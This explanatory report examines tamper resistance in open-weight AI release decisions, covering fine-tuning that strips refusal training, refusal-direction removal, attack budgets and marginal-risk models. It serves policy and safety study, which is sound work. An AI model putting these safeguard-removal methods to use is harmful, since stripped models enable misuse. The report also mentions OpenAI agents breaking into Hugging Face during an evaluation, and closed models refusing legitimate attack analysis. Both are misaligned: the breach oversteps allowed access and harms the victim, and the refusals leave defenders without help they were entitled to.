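# Tamper resistance in decisions to release open-weight AI models

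## Open-weight models, their safeguards and how these are removed

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight AI model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers usually train such models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can remove these refusals. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard like this.

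A developer deciding whether to publish weights can hold the model back until its safeguards are sufficiently hard to remove, or it can assume that somebody will remove them and assess what the model could do without them. Researchers have worked for years on making safeguards more durable. The central question of the subject is whether durability decides any releases, or whether developers and governments base their decisions on something else.

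### What publishing the weights changes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Moonshot AI's large model *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion of them, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Once training has fixed these numbers, the model is in effect a very large file. Running it takes the file, freely available software and enough hardware.

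The scale of access that Bengio and colleagues use runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, to chatbots and programming interfaces (APIs), to downloadable weights, to releases that also include the training data and code. A model is closed if outsiders can reach it only through its developer's website, app or API. The term "open source" requires more than downloadable weights, although people often use it interchangeably with "open-weight". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

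Safety depends on whose computer the model runs on. Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can look for suspicious patterns, run a classifier (a second, smaller model) that blocks dangerous answers, ban a user, fix a flaw for everybody at once, or switch the model off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer can still release a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, it cannot make anyone adopt it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, likewise writes that the developer keeps some operational control under every form of access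 except download, which leaves it none.

Many users also want a model that its developer no longer controls. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to its own work, and build on it without fearing that the provider will alter or retire it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company serves. All of this depends on people being free to retrain the model, so preventing changes to the weights would defeat much of the purpose of publishing them.

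### Service-level and built-in safeguards

A service-level safeguard is a filter, monitor or account check that a provider runs around a model. It is not part of the weights, so people who download them do not receive it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's first open-weight language models since 2019, says that businesses will in some contexts have to add their own protections to match those around OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems. Someone planning an attack will not add such protections, though a bank that installs gpt-oss may well do so.

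Built-in safeguards are part of the weights, so they are included when someone downloads the model. The most common is refusal training. After the main training, the developer uses feedback from people or other AI models to label answers as safe or unsafe, and adjusts the weights until the model declines unsafe requests. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biosecurity content before training and teaching the model to refuse afterwards.

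Refusal training can be removed at low cost because it leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. A model acquires its abilities in the main training run, which for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Refusal training follows and changes how the model responds to certain requests, but not most of what it learned about subjects such as chemistry or programming. The explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* describes refusals as a thin behavioural layer on top of that knowledge. An attacker who wants to remove the refusals only has to change the model's responses, because the model already has the knowledge. Attackers do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a modest set of new examples. A hospital or law firm would use the same method to adapt the model to its own documents. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama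 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) puts the cost of fine-tuning at orders of magnitude below that of creating a model from scratch.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training unintentionally. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that harmless, commonly used datasets had this effect, though less than deliberate attacks did. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to work with its own notes may therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests without ever noticing.

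Tampering is a change to a model's weights or internal workings that removes a built-in safeguard. A jailbreak leaves the safeguard in place and words a request so that the model answers despite its training. Jailbreaks can also work on closed models, where the provider may spot them and respond. An attacker needs neither method with some open-weight models. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks in 2026, the model refused only occasionally, and a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

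### Tamper resistance and the attack budget

No built-in safeguard can withstand unlimited effort, since an attacker with unlimited means could at least train a new model without it. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim about it means little unless it specifies an attack budget, meaning the data, computing power, skill and time that testers assume the attacker has. For example, a safeguard may withstand an afternoon of attempts by a hobbyist with one graphics chip but fail within a week against a funded team.

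Zhang argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field (virology, say), organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. The list is useful because an attacker may have some of these attributes and lack others. For example, a lone machine-learning engineer may easily remove a model's refusals but not know how to use the virology it then offers, while a trained virologist may understand the virology but be unable to remove the refusals.

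Someone who strips a model's safeguards can post the altered copy for others to use, and *The Open-Weight Problem* reports that such copies are freely available online. A test that assumes an unskilled attacker can therefore mislead, even if unskilled attackers are the main worry, because the safeguard has to hold against the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

The effort an attack takes depends heavily on whether the safeguard suppresses a behaviour or the model never learned the dangerous material. Removing refusals exposes what the model can already do, whereas filling a real gap in its knowledge requires the attacker to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes data and often expertise. *The Open-Weight Problem* summarises an experiment in which models trained without material on biological risks still scored well below an unfiltered model after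 fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. Claims about tamper resistance should include the size of the attack, as this one does.

Even when knowledge is filtered out of a model's training data, a user can paste it into the prompt or let the model search for it. Lermen and colleagues observed that filtering also does little where the same ability has both good and bad uses. For example, a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in software has most of what it needs to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues add that evaluators still struggle to measure reliably how robust any safeguard is, so its performance against real attackers is uncertain.

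### How the question arose, 2019 to 2024

The debate over releasing weights began before models had safeguards. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that produced coherent paragraphs of text, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the others for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that this staged release gave nine months to study the risks, and that OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. It also conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated outsiders could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already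 described. GPT-2 had no refusal training to remove, so the decision depended on what the model could do and who was likely to abuse it. Staged release also works only if the withheld weights don't leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion began as a hosted service in 2022, and its weights leaked twelve days later.

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and copies were soon circulating among people who had not applied. In July it published Llama 2 openly, including a chat version with extensive safety training. Meta's paper described that training in detail but, as Lermen and colleagues noticed, did not discuss the possibility that someone would remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. They did so themselves with one graphics chip, for less than $200. The original chat model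 had refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, while the altered one refused 5 and kept its general abilities. The experiment did not test whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm, and Lermen and colleagues thought the dangers of models at that time were limited. They advised assessing what fine-tuning could do before deciding to release a model. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), the computing time needed to strip a model's safety training fell from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Those models are now far behind the leading ones, but the results showed early on that refusal training alone offers very little tamper resistance.

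### Open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published the weights on 4 November. When Moonshot unveiled the model in October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta, as well as OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, on a widely used index. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December.

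Closed models remain ahead of open-weight models, and several groups have tried to measure the gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The *Open-weight models* page from the research group Epoch AI collects similar comparisons, and the group's own index merges many benchmarks into one scale. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), also from Epoch AI, covers hacking ability alone, as do AISI's tests, which combine 70 short tasks with longer attacks on simulated networks.

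| Measured by | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 (its predecessor) | 4–7 months |

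An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions, which suggests that public tests make the gap between open-weight and closed models look somewhat smaller than it is. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

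AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. It treats this lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It is unclear how long the lag will last. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI says it cannot predict from its measurements whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

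## Why release cannot be undone and what that demands of a safeguard

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were then downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI can't undo that release, because nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already hold.

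A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take published weights back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls this asymmetry a defining feature of managing the risks of open-weight models.

### From permanent copies to permanent safeguards

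After a developer releases a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies, and their only protection is the safeguards it built in before release. Attackers can work on those copies in private, fail as often as they like without being banned, and try again years later with a better method or cheaper chips. One success is enough, because the successful attacker can share the altered model. A built-in safeguard therefore has to withstand every attack that anyone tries for as long as the model could help with serious harm.

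A closed model's safeguard only has to hold until the next patch, as long as the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too, and that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the best-resourced attackers. As of December 2025, they knew of no publicly confirmed theft.

No built-in safeguard withstands unlimited effort, so Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make tampering too burdensome to be worthwhile. How burdensome a safeguard makes tampering, and for how long, depends partly on attacks that have not been developed yet.

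### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

Developers can test a safeguard only against attacks they know about. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) formalizes this limit, measuring resistance by the number of training updates an attack needs. A guarantee covers only the attack or family of attacks it specifies, and a guarantee about a family must hold for every attack in it.

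Casper and colleagues found that researchers train models to resist a narrow class of attacks and test them mainly with fine-tuning. An attacker could also merge the model with another one, delete some of its weights, or store the weights at lower precision. Researchers had not yet systematically tried these methods against models trained to resist tampering.

New ways to remove safeguards turn up after release. In 2024, researchers showed that they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites this as evidence of how shallow refusals are. Meta had released Llama 2 in 2023, before the method was published, and could not protect the copies already in circulation.

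Known attacks also become cheaper, as the removal of refusals did between 2022 and 2024, and so does using the stripped model. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. A developer who relies on misuse being expensive may therefore be relying on outdated prices.

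Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If tests miss a danger, the developer can correct it after releasing a closed model but not after releasing an open-weight one.

### How a small monthly risk adds up

The longer a fixed safeguard is in use, the more likely it is that someone has found a way to remove it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that somebody publishes a working removal method. The probability that the safeguard survives n months is then 0.95^n, which is 0.54 after 12 months and 0.29 after 24. Suppose also that a closed model's safeguard breaks just as often, but its developer patches it two weeks after each break.

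| Time since release | Chance that the open-weight safeguard has survived | Average time without a working safeguard, open-weight model | Average time without a working safeguard, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 66% | 1.4 months | 6 days |
| 12 months | 54% | 3 months | 8 days |
| 24 months | 29% | 10 months | 17 days |

The two safeguards are equally strong, so the difference in protection comes entirely from whether they can be repaired. The open-weight model also stays unprotected after the two years end.

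The illustration assumes a constant monthly risk, but the risk may change over time. A safeguard that survives heavy scrutiny in its first months deserves more trust than it did at release. Better attack tools, however, raise the risk. If it grew by half a percentage point each month, the chance of surviving a year would fall from 0.54 to 0.38. The figures also slightly favor the closed model, because its developer has to notice a break before patching it, and the patch cannot take back instructions that somebody obtained in the meantime.

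The figure of 5% a month is optimistic for the safeguards that developers have now. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), attackers could undo existing tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of such defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Even several thousand steps might take an attacker a few minutes and cost tens of dollars.

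### The reply from obsolescence

The danger from a released model may fade even though copies of it are permanent. Its abilities are less useful to an attacker once the same abilities are freely available elsewhere, or once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. If the danger does fade this way, a safeguard has to last only until one of these things happens.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best closed models. If a developer published a model as capable as those, other open-weight models might take roughly eight months to match it. The safeguard in the illustration has a 34% chance of failing in that time, compared with 71% over two years. With the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lead falls to about three months and the chance of failure to 14%. A model that is no more capable than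 existing open-weight models has no lead, so its safeguards prevent very little that an attacker could not already do.

This is a serious reply because it replaces an impossible demand with one that a good safeguard might meet. However, it fails if the release itself sets the new baseline, the level of risk against which people judge the next release. A developer might publish the first open-weight model with some dangerous ability, arguing that its rivals will have done the same within eight months. Those rivals may have been holding back, and may now publish because the ability is already out. The first release would then have caused the availability that was used to justify it. Bengio and colleagues warn that risk can also build up across successive releases even if each adds an amount that looks acceptable.

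The reply also fails if defences do not improve. Thinking Machines concedes that its plan for reaching open weights works only if defences improve as quickly as the models do. In software, finding a flaw makes nobody safer until someone has written, checked and installed a fix. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly repairs followed. Defences against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against risks from AI. If nobody strengthens these defences, a two-year-old model's advice on making a pathogen is as dangerous as it was on the day of release,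 even if newer models are far more capable.

### What a developer can still do after release

A developer that regrets a release can withdraw the download, and sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove other people's copies. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual attackers. Determined attackers can find the model elsewhere, or may have saved it already. AISI expects that halting downloads would slow a model's spread but not reverse it. Withdrawing a model might therefore achieve something in the first hours, but very little after months of downloads.

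AISI also suggests replacing the withdrawn model with a safer one, so that the old version falls out of use sooner. This should help with accidents, because companies that built products on the flawed model will usually want the corrected version. But an attacker who prefers the old model has no reason to switch.

Tracing copies is a third possibility. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights alone which model a copy descends from, and developers can plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model. Some watermarks depend on a step in the text-generating software that users can switch off, while others are part of the weights and harder to remove. Tse and colleagues judge that people can defeat both watermarks in the weights and tests of descent with some effort, though these methods make anonymous misuse harder. AISI likens them to fingerprints in a criminal investigation.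 They may help investigators establish where a model came from after somebody has used it, but only if the investigators get a copy, which may never happen if an attacker keeps the model on a private machine.

The size of the largest models also gives hosting companies some influence. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of its current model. Few people own such a cluster, so many attackers would have to use a hosting company, which can check its customers and refuse service. Tse and colleagues consider these companies and the sites that distribute models the main means of control left after release. Hosting companies offer no protection against a state or a rich criminal group with its own chips, and they will matter less as smaller models become as capable as the largest ones are now.

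None of this amounts to a recall. If a developer decides after release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the framework by Tse and colleagues offers only responses by the wider ecosystem, because the release is irreversible.

### What waiting gains and what it costs

A developer that withholds a model's weights now can still publish them later. Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to publish today can become less risky as defences improve and evidence accumulates. In the meantime, a monitored service lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model, but it reveals little about tamper resistance because users of an ordinary service cannot access the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is a better test because customers can retrain the model, while the provider keeps the weights and can revoke access. However, it also allows more misuse than an ordinary service. Vetted researchers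 with direct access to the weights could attack the safeguard itself.

The delay also gives defenders time, if they can use it. Commey models a head start in which selected defenders receive a model before the public does. They finish putting protections in place at an average rate of μ per year, while well-resourced attackers obtain an equivalent model by other means, such as theft or a foreign release, at a rate of λ per year. If both waiting times follow exponential distributions, the probability that the defenders finish before the attackers and within a head start of τ years is:

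μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), a head start of eight months succeeds about 65% of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), a head start of a year succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps because the probability of success can never exceed one in nine. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the formula is more useful for seeing what a claim about "buying time" assumes than for predicting the outcome of a particular delay.

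Holding a model back can put some attackers ahead of defenders. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. Withholding does more against opportunists, who have few other ways to get such a model and would gain almost all of its abilities from a release. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanent control was the best policy in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. The baseline also assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse even though experts can remove them. That looks optimistic, since an opportunist can download a copy from which an expert has already removed the safeguards.

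Restricted access to AI models hindered defenders in July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands. It then completed the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. This is only one incident, and nobody has measured how often closed models obstruct such work. Commey notes that a provider could instead give known responders special access in an emergency, or an organisation could keep a vetted model on its own machines without anyone publishing the weights.

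A developer that withholds a model's weights until its safeguards are durable also slows some of the research that could make them durable. Thinking Machines credits people who could study open weights directly with discovering how shallow refusals are. Private access for vetted researchers would preserve some of that work, but only for those the developer chooses to admit.

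## Marginal risk when safeguards can be removed

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have one that is just as useful to them, and many arguments about publishing weights depend on how large the marginal risk is. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security.

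### The six steps

The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time, because a label such as "cybersecurity risk" covers threats that work quite differently. The steps are:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, from spam filters to criminal law.
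4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open-weight models for this purpose. Defenders could also use the same models to find flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. Open-weight models have become far better at hacking since they wrote this in February 2024, so applying the same six steps could lead to a different conclusion now.

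The other case was sexual images of real people, made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person and share the result with people who have no technical skill. Some of these generators run on a phone, and users can easily get around their safeguards. Incidents had already harmed people, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. In both cases, developers cannot recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards, so these two properties do not determine how much risk a release adds.

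Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six of them incomplete. For example, showing that an open-weight model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens does not establish that the model adds risk, because such information is also on the internet. They stressed that an incomplete study could still be correct, but that it was insufficient as evidence of added risk.

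The framework caught on quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, restated its six steps within three months, and the US government's 2024 review of open-weight models also considered marginal risk. The concept suits release decisions because developers need to know what publishing a model would change. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. But Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete rule for releases. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it misses threats that nobody has thought of.

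### Comparing models without their safeguards

A skilled attacker can strip the safeguards from both the new model a developer wants to publish and the older models the developer compares it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an attacker using the best existing open-weight model completes a hacking task 15% of the time while its safeguards work and 30% once they are removed. For the new model, the figures are 12% and 36%.

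| New model | Existing model | Apparent change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| As released (12%) | As released (15%) | −3 points |
| As released (12%) | Stripped (30%) | −18 points |
| Stripped (36%) | As released (15%) | +21 points |
| Stripped (36%) | Stripped (30%) | +6 points |

Only the last row shows what the attacker gains. A developer who tests both models as released would conclude that the new one is safer, while a critic who removes the safeguards from only the new one would overstate the danger. Refusal training lowers the new model's figure from 36% to 12%, but it doesn't protect against someone who can remove it.

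Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the abilities that a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning. They also advise developers to estimate in advance how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with model size, so testing only the released version may miss more of the danger in a larger model.

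The example also shows a limit to what tamper resistance can achieve. If the new model's safeguards were unbreakable, the attacker would go back to the old model and succeed 30% of the time. Perfect safeguards would therefore lower the risk by only 6 percentage points, which is the marginal risk of the stripped model.

### How the answer depends on the baseline

To compare baselines, suppose the same attacker succeeds 10% of the time without AI. The best closed model could raise this to 50% without safeguards, but the provider's filters and account bans limit the attacker to 20%.

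| Baseline | Attacker's success with the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model (36%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | +26 points |
| Best open-weight model, stripped | 30% | +6 points |
| Best closed model, as attackers can use it | 20% | +16 points |
| Best closed model, without safeguards | 50% | −14 points |

A developer who argues that closed models can already do more is relying on the last row, which counts an ability that attackers cannot reach. Kapoor and colleagues warn that closed models' safeguards fail too, and that customers can sometimes undo safety training through a provider's own fine-tuning service, so it is also a mistake to assume that closed models are safe. If jailbreaks let the attacker succeed 35% of the time with the closed model, publishing the new model would add only 1 percentage point.

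Attackers can choose among the tools they already have, so the effect of a single release is how much it adds over the best of those tools. In the table, the best existing tool is the open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and the release adds 6 points. The comparison with no AI is still useful because it measures how much risk AI has added in total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes this comparison for attacks such as ransomware against small companies. It estimates the risk if criminals made no significant use of AI, then the risk if all of them used it fully.

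*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or the most dangerous models already available. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework mentioned existing open-weight models, while Amazon's compared its models with publicly available research and tools such as internet search.

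Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive checks, and a model well below them gets lighter ones. As the table shows, this scale could lead to too little testing of a model that is well behind the closed models but well ahead of every other open-weight model. Their framework partly compensates by setting a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous when anyone can download the model.

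A new release may add risk even if an equally capable model with its safeguards removed already exists. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before a company can weaken its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse: attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply to publishing weights. A new model that is famous and easy to install might fail all three. Harm from accidents also grows with the number of users. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, releasing a second model that does the same will harm more people, even if it is no worse than the first.

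### Small increases that add up

Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully describe its own release as a small step, but the risk is 63% higher after ten releases (1.05^10 = 1.63) and 165% higher after twenty. If the industry publishes one such model a month, the first ten take less than a year.

If each release raises risk by 5%, the increases also grow in absolute terms. From a starting risk of 1,000 expected deaths a year, the first release adds 50 and the tenth adds 78. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

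Removable safeguards can hide this growth. Each new model may refuse harmful requests more reliably than the last but be more dangerous once its safeguards are removed. Tests of the models as released would then show the risk falling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns more broadly that a moving baseline can let total risk rise undetected.

One remedy is a fixed limit on total risk. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) held that companies or regulators must set a stable limit before they use marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects basing open-weight release decisions on a comparison with the developer's previous release. With a limit of 40% above the starting level, the first six releases in the example would pass, raising total risk by 34%, and the seventh would exceed the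 limit. The seventh developer could fairly complain that its model raises risk by no larger a percentage than each earlier model did. The limit would also leave the earlier models in circulation, and it would work only if somebody could measure total risk and hold every developer to the limit.

Better defences could also limit how much risk accumulates. If they cut the risk by 3% between one release and the next, ten releases add about 20% instead of 63%. If they cut it by 5%, the total falls slightly. This approach would allow releases to continue indefinitely, but there is little evidence so far for the defences it relies on.

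Developers can also reply that refusing to publish would change little, since others would publish anyway. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* estimated that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a third to a tenth of the total. But a developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than that if each developer is likely to cause the harm alone. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and it falls to 96% if one developer stops, so each can say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

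Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker develops cancer after working in five companies' asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each company can say that the worker would have become ill even without its mine, yet some courts would hold all five liable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that companies may act recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. The reply may therefore be correct for each developer, but it gives no reason to think that the total risk is acceptable. The total matters to a government because it can restrain all the developers at once.

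### What removable safeguards are still worth

Most people who download a model will never try to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive. Unless fine-tuning accidentally weakens it, a removable safeguard still works when a person in distress asks about suicide or a company uses the model for customer service. It may also deter casual misusers, at least until they find a copy without it.

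Safeguards have a cost as well, because they sometimes refuse legitimate work, such as the analysis of an attack. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey weighs the misuse they deter against this friction. The equation below compares the value to society, W, of publishing a model with ordinary safeguards and of publishing the same model with minimal restrictions:

W(safeguarded) − W(unrestricted) = (δm − βfd + b_G − b_O)/ρ + I_O − I_G

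A positive result favours keeping the safeguards. The terms are:

- **m** is the yearly harm that opportunists, meaning attackers with few resources, would do with the unrestricted model.
- **δ** is the share of that harm that the safeguards deter.
- **d** is how much the unrestricted model strengthens defenders.
- **β** is the yearly harm that each unit of this added strength prevents.
- **f** is the fraction of this protection that defenders lose because the safeguards get in their way.
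- **b_G** and **b_O** are the other yearly benefits of the safeguarded and the unrestricted release, such as privacy and competition.
- **ρ** is the discount rate. Dividing by it converts a constant yearly amount into its total value today.
- **I_G** and **I_O** are the one-time losses from the fact that nobody can recall the safeguarded or the unrestricted model.

Skilled attackers do not appear in the equation because Commey assumes that they can remove the safeguards. They would therefore do the same harm with either version, and that harm cancels out. As in the comparison of stripped models, all of the safeguards' value has to come from their effect on everyone else.

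Suppose that opportunists would cause 100 units of harm a year (m = 100) and the safeguards deter 60% of it (δ = 0.6). Defenders with the unrestricted model would prevent 300 units (β = 1, d = 300), but the safeguards cost them 10% of that (f = 0.1). The safeguarded version has 10 units a year less in other benefits and 20 units less in one-time losses, and the discount rate is 0.25. The result is (60 − 30 − 10)/0.25 + 20 = 100, so the safeguards are worth having. Changing one number at a time can reverse this:

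| Change | Misuse deterred per year | Protection lost per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | +100 |
| Safeguards deter only 20% of casual misuse | 20 | 30 | −60 |
| Opportunists would do only 40 units of harm | 24 | 30 | −44 |
| Safeguards cost defenders 25% of their protection | 60 | 75 | −80 |

With the other starting values, the safeguards break even when they deter 35% of casual misuse. Commey's own illustrative values include a 13% loss of protection for defenders but no value for β. If β is 1, they give a similar break-even point of about 33%, well below the 62% of casual misuse that Commey assumes the safeguards deter.

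Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which harm rises disproportionately as attackers gain on defenders. Immediate release with safeguards was the best option in 43.6% of them, and minimally restricted release was best in 6.8%. The other two options were permanent control and a head start for defenders. These shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose and are not probabilities. Deterrence was at least 30% in the main set of combinations and at least 10% in the widest, so Commey did not test safeguards that deter almost nobody.

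### What the model leaves out

Deterrence could fall that low as copies with the safeguards removed spread. In the model, deterrence stays constant forever, and actors do not learn from one another's success in obtaining a capability. If deterrence instead halves every year, the total value of deterred misuse in the starting example falls from 240 to about 64, and the overall result falls from +100 to −76.

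But defenders can download the stripped copies too. If the friction they face also halves every year, the result is about +12. A bank or hospital may be unwilling to install an altered model from an unknown source, so friction could well last longer than deterrence. Nobody has measured how large either is at first or how quickly it declines. Commey recommends that developers separately test how much safeguards deter casual users and how much they hinder legitimate ones.

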